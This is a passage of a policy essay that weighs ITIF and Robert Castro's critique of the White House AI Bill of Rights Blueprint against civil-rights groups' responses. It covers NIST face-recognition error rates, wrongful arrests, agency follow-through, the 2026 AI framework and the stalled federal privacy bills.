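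Results still vary widely. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which searches produce false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and another in which no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women. The size of each group in the database affects these figures, and NIST's database contained over three times as many East Asian women as East European women. But NIST also highlights a rate 19 times higher for West African women, even though they were the smallest group. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the problem persists even with good photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data contains too few faces from a group.

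The best algorithms show what the technology can do, which is a good argument against banning it. But when a shop or police force misidentifies someone, only the algorithm that organisation chose affects that person. Grother and colleagues therefore wrote that owners need to know how their own algorithm performs. In slides with data up to 2026, Grother reported "broad durable gains" in accuracy but named the use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

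ITIF itself said in 2020 that governments should use only the most accurate algorithms, and in 2022 it asked for federal purchasing standards on error rates. Those requests are sensible, but they are rules for a particular technology, and ITIF did not ask for the same tests of officers who compare faces by eye.

### Recognition, inference and wrongful arrests

ITIF also warned against lumping face recognition together with attempts to infer someone's age or emotions, and that warning has held up well. Grother and colleagues had similarly complained in 2019 that critics of face recognition often cited two studies in which software performed poorly on Black women, although that software guessed people's gender and did not identify them. Inference tools also vary in accuracy. Age estimation had more evidence behind it than emotion recognition, and ITIF cited a margin of error of 2.79 years for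 one company's age estimates.

NIST has since split its programme into separate evaluations of face recognition and facial analysis, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. It also tests age estimation, which ITIF had asked for in 2022. Errors and demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But the warning was about OSTP's request for information. In the Blueprint, OSTP correctly attributed wrongful arrests to face recognition.

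Those arrests are also relevant to AI myopia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented cases in the United States up to March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The algorithm made a bad match, but as Castro's argument suggests, better police work would have prevented the arrest, because watching the video would have ruled her out.

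NIST's account of police searches also supports this argument. Investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. A human reviewer then has to choose among them or reject them all. Grother and colleagues noted evidence that people often do this badly, and replacing the algorithm won't fix that. But the Blueprint covers systems that only assist human decisions, and OSTP wanted tests to account for the people who operate them, so it didn't overlook this problem.

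### From the Blueprint to the 2026 framework

The Center kept its position as federal policy changed. In April 2023, it urged the Biden administration to avoid precautionary rules for AI (ITIF, *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI*, 2023). In December 2025, according to ITIF, it said that a Trump White House order on AI sent "the right message" about fragmented state laws.

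The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress published in March 2026, comes close to several of Castro's principles. It would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything "that would be lawful if performed without AI", which resembles his rule against pro-human bias. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. The framework would leave AI to existing regulators in each sector and create no new federal rulemaking body. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, which Castro recommended in 2023 as a way for companies to try out products under temporary exemptions from some rules.

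In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) called the White House's plan the agenda Congress "should have been pursuing all along". He especially welcomed the proposal to override burdensome state AI laws, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow adoption and raise costs. He still wanted states to be able to enforce "generally applicable laws", which is consistent with his argument since 2022 that the harms are not specific to AI.

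Castro was less consistent about AI myopia. The White House asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled impersonation scams, and he praised it for recognising "real harms" such as AI-enabled fraud. Swindlers impersonated people long before AI, so by the standard he applied to the Blueprint, Congress should target all such scams, whether or not they use AI. He probably judged this proposal differently because it gives the police more help and puts no new duties on businesses that use AI. If so, he objected to the Blueprint mainly because of the burden on those businesses, and less because of its focus on AI.

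The framework does not mention discrimination in hiring, lending or housing. An older applicant rejected by an employer's software could still sue under general discrimination law. But if a state required employers to tell applicants about the software, Congress could override that requirement as an undue burden.

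## What civil-rights groups praised, and what they asked for next

Several leading civil-rights organisations praised the Blueprint on the day Castro condemned it, and nearly all asked for further action. None of them mentioned ITIF or the Center in their statements.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, urged the White House in 2021 to make civil rights a priority in AI policy. In the coalition's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination*, its president, Maya Wiley, said the principles could help unlock "AI's promise" while guarding against its risks. She said the results would depend on how federal, state and local bodies put the blueprint into practice, and she did not name any gaps in the text.

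The Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil-rights law organisation founded by the NAACP and separate from it since 1957, was more critical. LDF (2022) praised the Blueprint's calls to tell people when a system is in use, let them opt out, and test for bias at every stage. But it had "deep concerns" about the exceptions for law enforcement and national security, where it thought the dangers were especially acute for Black and Brown communities. It wanted federal agencies, including law-enforcement and national-security agencies, to write the principles into their policies and contracts.

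In the American Civil Liberties Union's statement, ReNika Moore, who directs its Racial Justice Program, called the Blueprint "an important step" but asked for enforcement, regulation and "no loopholes or carve-outs". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed principles that covered both government and business. David Brody, one of its lawyers, said that carrying them out fully would take an act of Congress, and that he wanted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

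Digital-rights groups reacted in much the same way. In *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed the White House's recognition of "very real harms" but said the administration now had to build the framework and make the government's own systems comply. A week later, in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, Winters (2022) identified expectations that organisations could act on immediately and promised that EPIC would push for laws to back them.

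The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) praised the Blueprint's practical examples. Its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said in The Record's *White House releases AI ‘bill of rights’ blueprint, calling for privacy protections* that the Blueprint would work better on top of a comprehensive federal privacy law. Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, admired the Blueprint's concern for communities as well as individuals. Her opinion piece *AI Bill of Rights* also listed what was missing, including specific protection for low-wage workers whose jobs are managed by algorithms.

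These groups had a stake in the Blueprint, and some of what they praised was their own advice, which OSTP had taken. CDT (2022) wrote that it had worked with the ACLU, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee, the Leadership Conference and LDF throughout OSTP's consultation. The Blueprint also cites research by CDT and Data & Society.

Two weeks after publishing the Blueprint, the White House (2022) collected favourable quotations about it but left out most of the demands. It omitted LDF's and the ACLU's objections about the police, Brody's appeal to Congress, and EPIC's request about federal systems. It kept Consumer Reports' request that Congress turn the recommendations into law.

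At least one civil-rights group, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), opposed the Blueprint. Albert Fox Cahn of S.T.O.P. (2022) said, "We don't need a blueprint, we need bans." The group feared that the Blueprint would make police surveillance seem normal.

### Why they saw a civil-rights problem

The groups worried about scale. LDF wrote that automated systems "now permeate every area of our lives", and Wiley said technology could "turbocharge" discrimination in jobs, housing, lending and criminal justice. Brody argued that these systems cannot tell an acceptable pattern in the data from one that past injustice produced.

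Suppose a bank's staff used to turn down reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, and the bank now trains a program on its old loans. The records contain few repaid loans from that neighbourhood, so the program may learn to turn down reliable borrowers there too, even if nobody at the bank intends or notices it.

Opacity makes it harder to notice. In comments sent to OSTP in October 2025, EPIC wrote that regulators often cannot work out how a system weighed the facts about a person, and that sometimes its makers can't either. Haven (2022), in *How to Read the White House’s Blueprint*, wrote that people need both transparency, which tells them that an organisation used a system, and accountability, which gives them a chance to get redress and have the system changed.

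Haven also argued that American law focuses on individuals and largely ignores harm to groups. OSTP had written that the effects of automated systems may be easiest to see in whole communities, which it defined broadly to include neighbourhoods, social networks and Indigenous groups.

Castro and the civil-rights groups agreed on more than their tone suggests. LDF was pleased that the Blueprint "reaffirms that civil rights laws apply" to automated systems, and Castro started from the same premise. Brody's point about historical data supports Castro's claim that the harms are not specific to AI, since the bias began with people. From this, Castro concluded that the law should deal with biased decisions from any source and Brody concluded that data and software need safeguards, though Congress could do both.

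Castro asked whether biased lending was already illegal. The civil-rights groups asked how a borrower would discover it, and Castro had no good answer. But the groups' October statements did not compare software with the people it replaces, so they did not address his later argument that a program might be fairer than a recruiter. The statements also gave no figures on how common the harms were.

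Castro's position does least to address community harm. Disparate impact law compares only groups defined by a protected trait, and living in a particular neighbourhood isn't one. But Haven did not explain who would bring a claim on a neighbourhood's behalf.

She came closest to answering the Center when she wrote that "unproven industry claims about innovation and competitiveness" must not override justice and dignity. She did not say whose claims she meant, but what Castro had said about China was unproven.

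### No force, and an exception for the police

Castro and the civil-rights groups both complained that the Blueprint was not binding, but for nearly opposite reasons. Castro wanted a binding data protection law instead, with no special rules for algorithms. The civil-rights groups wanted the Blueprint's principles to become binding, and most of them treated the document as a first step.

Responding to critics who said the Blueprint was unenforceable, Haven pointed out that the original Bill of Rights was not enforceable when first drafted either. The comparison is weak because Congress sent those amendments to the states for ratification, whereas OSTP did not submit the Blueprint to any legislature.

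The complaint about the police is stronger, because OSTP used wrongful arrests to show why people need protection from automated systems and then exempted lawful police activity in its disclaimer. Harlan Yu, the director of Upturn, said at the Brookings Institution event in December 2022 that he was "extremely troubled" by the exemption, though he accepted that politics probably required it. Haven guessed from the disclaimer's length that OSTP had negotiated it line by line with other parts of the government.

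That left the agencies, and Yu doubted that they were ready. Biden had ordered them to write plans on racial equity, but when the plans came out in 2022, only a few dealt with technology, by Yu's count. The list of agency actions that the White House published with the Blueprint, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), included some older work, such as guidance on disability and hiring algorithms that the EEOC and the Justice Department had released five months earlier.

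Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) argue in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that agencies should govern AI in the fields they know, and that the country does not need a new AI regulator. Deirdre Mulligan worked at OSTP in 2023 and 2024. Castro also preferred existing regulators, so the disagreement was about what those regulators should require.

### What agencies did in the first year

Starting in October 2023, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of all 15 federal departments for signs that they had responded. Only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done something since its publication that fitted at least one of its principles. (The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Twelve out of 15 leaves three, but it names only Interior and Transportation as exceptions,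 and later calls Transportation the lone laggard.)

Much of this work had started before the Blueprint. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021, and NIST began its risk management framework that July. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI after the Blueprint, in December 2022, but did so to comply with an executive order Trump issued in December 2020. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect was "limited to non-existent", and that binding orders and public alarm after ChatGPT's release probably mattered more.

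The study could have missed some of the Blueprint's influence because the researchers did not interview officials, and an official who borrowed an idea from a white paper had no reason to record it. They also did not systematically study independent agencies, including the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two of the bodies best placed to act on algorithmic discrimination. Even so, the study supports the groups' fear that a voluntary document would change little. It also weakens Castro's warning, because a document that agencies mostly ignored is unlikely to have held back the AI industry much.

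In April 2023, the Justice Department, the EEOC, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a joint statement on enforcing the law against discrimination by automated systems. The statement would have suited both sides. Castro had asked regulators for that sort of explanation two months earlier.

### The executive order and its reversal

The groups next asked for requirements that agencies would have to follow. They made this request in August 2023 in the ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), before Biden signed his order on AI that October. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out a president's policies, then drafted rules for the government's own use of AI.

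The Leadership Conference (2023) and its allies, including CDT, told OMB that the draft put the Blueprint's principles "into practice across agencies". The draft listed uses of AI that affect people's rights and required agencies to assess their risks, test the systems in realistic conditions, monitor them and offer people a remedy. The groups' main worry was that each agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements for a system, and they wanted waivers to be public, temporary and open to challenge. They also argued that the draft's rules on notice and remedies for people claiming public benefits fell short of what the Constitution already requires.

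OMB issued its final guidance in March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December to put minimum safeguards in place for AI systems affecting rights or safety, or stop using those systems, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The guidance covered federal police work, which answered part of LDF's complaint, but it did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and OMB replaced the guidance that April. The new version keeps some of what the groups wanted, since "high-impact" AI still requires testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. But it dropped the requirement to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint had no legal force, so there was nothing for Trump to revoke, and it remains available on an archived copy of Biden's White House website.

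In September 2025 OSTP asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. EPIC told OSTP to withdraw the question. OSTP had noted that many of the relevant laws predate AI, and EPIC replied that this was a reason for more protection.

By 2025 the groups were mostly defending state laws. That year CDT and more than 50 other organisations opposed a proposal in Congress to suspend state regulation of AI. They said it could even block enforcement of state civil-rights laws. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, but members of the House were trying to revive the idea by November, according to California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2025).

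In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People*, EPIC attacks the March 2026 framework for the same reason and calls its recommendations vague. EPIC also points out that the framework does not change any law by itself, but neither did the Blueprint, which EPIC had welcomed. Castro had dismissed the Blueprint as non-binding, then praised the framework, which is also non-binding. His position is easier to defend, since the framework asks Congress to legislate, as he had wanted in 2022. But both clearly cared more about the content of the documents than their legal force.

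### The fight over a federal privacy law

In October 2022, Castro and the Lawyers' Committee both wanted Congress to act on a comprehensive privacy law. A House committee had passed the ADPPA by a large majority that July, but the bill never reached the House floor. Jain (2024), of CDT, noted this in testimony to Congress on the bill's successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA).

There was agreement that a law was needed, but not on what it should contain. The ADPPA and early versions of APRA included civil-rights protections, but in June 2024 lawmakers removed them from APRA, along with a requirement to assess the impact of AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee, the Leadership Conference, the ACLU and 53 other organisations demanded that Congress restore the provisions or stop the bill (Lawyers' Committee, *Civil Society Organizations Urge Markup Delay for Privacy Bill*). They argued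 that companies now use personal data to decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at school, so a privacy law that ignores discrimination misses the worst abuses. By September, the Leadership Conference (2024) reported that progress had "fizzled out".

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026.

| Bill | Civil-rights protections | Lawsuits by individuals | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
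| ADPPA (2022) | Yes | Limited | Passed committee, no floor vote |
| APRA (2024) | Removed in June 2024 | Limited | Stalled |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | None, according to the Leadership Conference | No | Subcommittee hearing in June 2026 |

The new bill would let people delete and correct their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. ITIF (2026) quoted Castro as saying Congress "should move forward" with legislation like it. The Leadership Conference repeated in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026) that it wanted a federal law, but said this one would leave people "worse off".

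If Castro was right in 2022 that existing discrimination law is enough, a privacy bill doesn't need a civil-rights section. The civil-rights groups' case for including one has become stronger since then, because federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact law.

The bill's limit on collecting data is also in dispute. It would let a company collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for any purpose it discloses. A torch app that listed advertising as a purpose could therefore collect data useful for advertising, at least until the user opted out. Maryland's law allows only what is reasonably necessary for the product the customer asked for, so the app could collect only what it reasonably needed to work as a torch.

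ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won’t Work* defends the looser rule on the grounds that most state privacy laws use the same language. This is a stronger argument that the bill could pass than that it would work. In EPIC's response to the bill, *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it*, Fitzgerald (2026) quotes Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a similar rule and called it an "exploitable standard".

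ITIF likewise points out that hardly any state privacy law lets individuals sue. The bill would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Fitzgerald replies that such laws are seldom enforced, and cites an Illinois biometric data law under which private lawsuits forced Clearview AI to stop selling its face recognition system to private companies. One success doesn't show that lawsuits usually work so well, but *Mobley v. Workday* has continued without the federal government's help only because the law allowed Mobley to sue. Under the compromise in the two earlier bills, people could get a court to stop a violation but could not claim fixed sums set by the statute.

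The biggest disagreement is over state law. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Its supporters, who include more than 100 state and local chambers of commerce, want to replace a patchwork of privacy laws in 22 states. Fitzgerald, who opposes the bill, thinks it would override laws including Colorado's AI law and state civil-rights laws in cases where someone uses personal data to discriminate. But the Supreme Court has suggested that such clauses may not reach laws with only a remote connection to the subject. If she is right, the bill would stop states from enforcing some of the general laws that Castro said in March 2026 they should keep.

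Two Republicans also had doubts at the 3 June hearing, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack thought people should have to opt in before companies share their data, and Cliff Bentz admitted that he often clicks "yes" without reading. The day before, a dozen states led by California had asked Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill*.

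No vote on the bill has been reported since the hearing. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.
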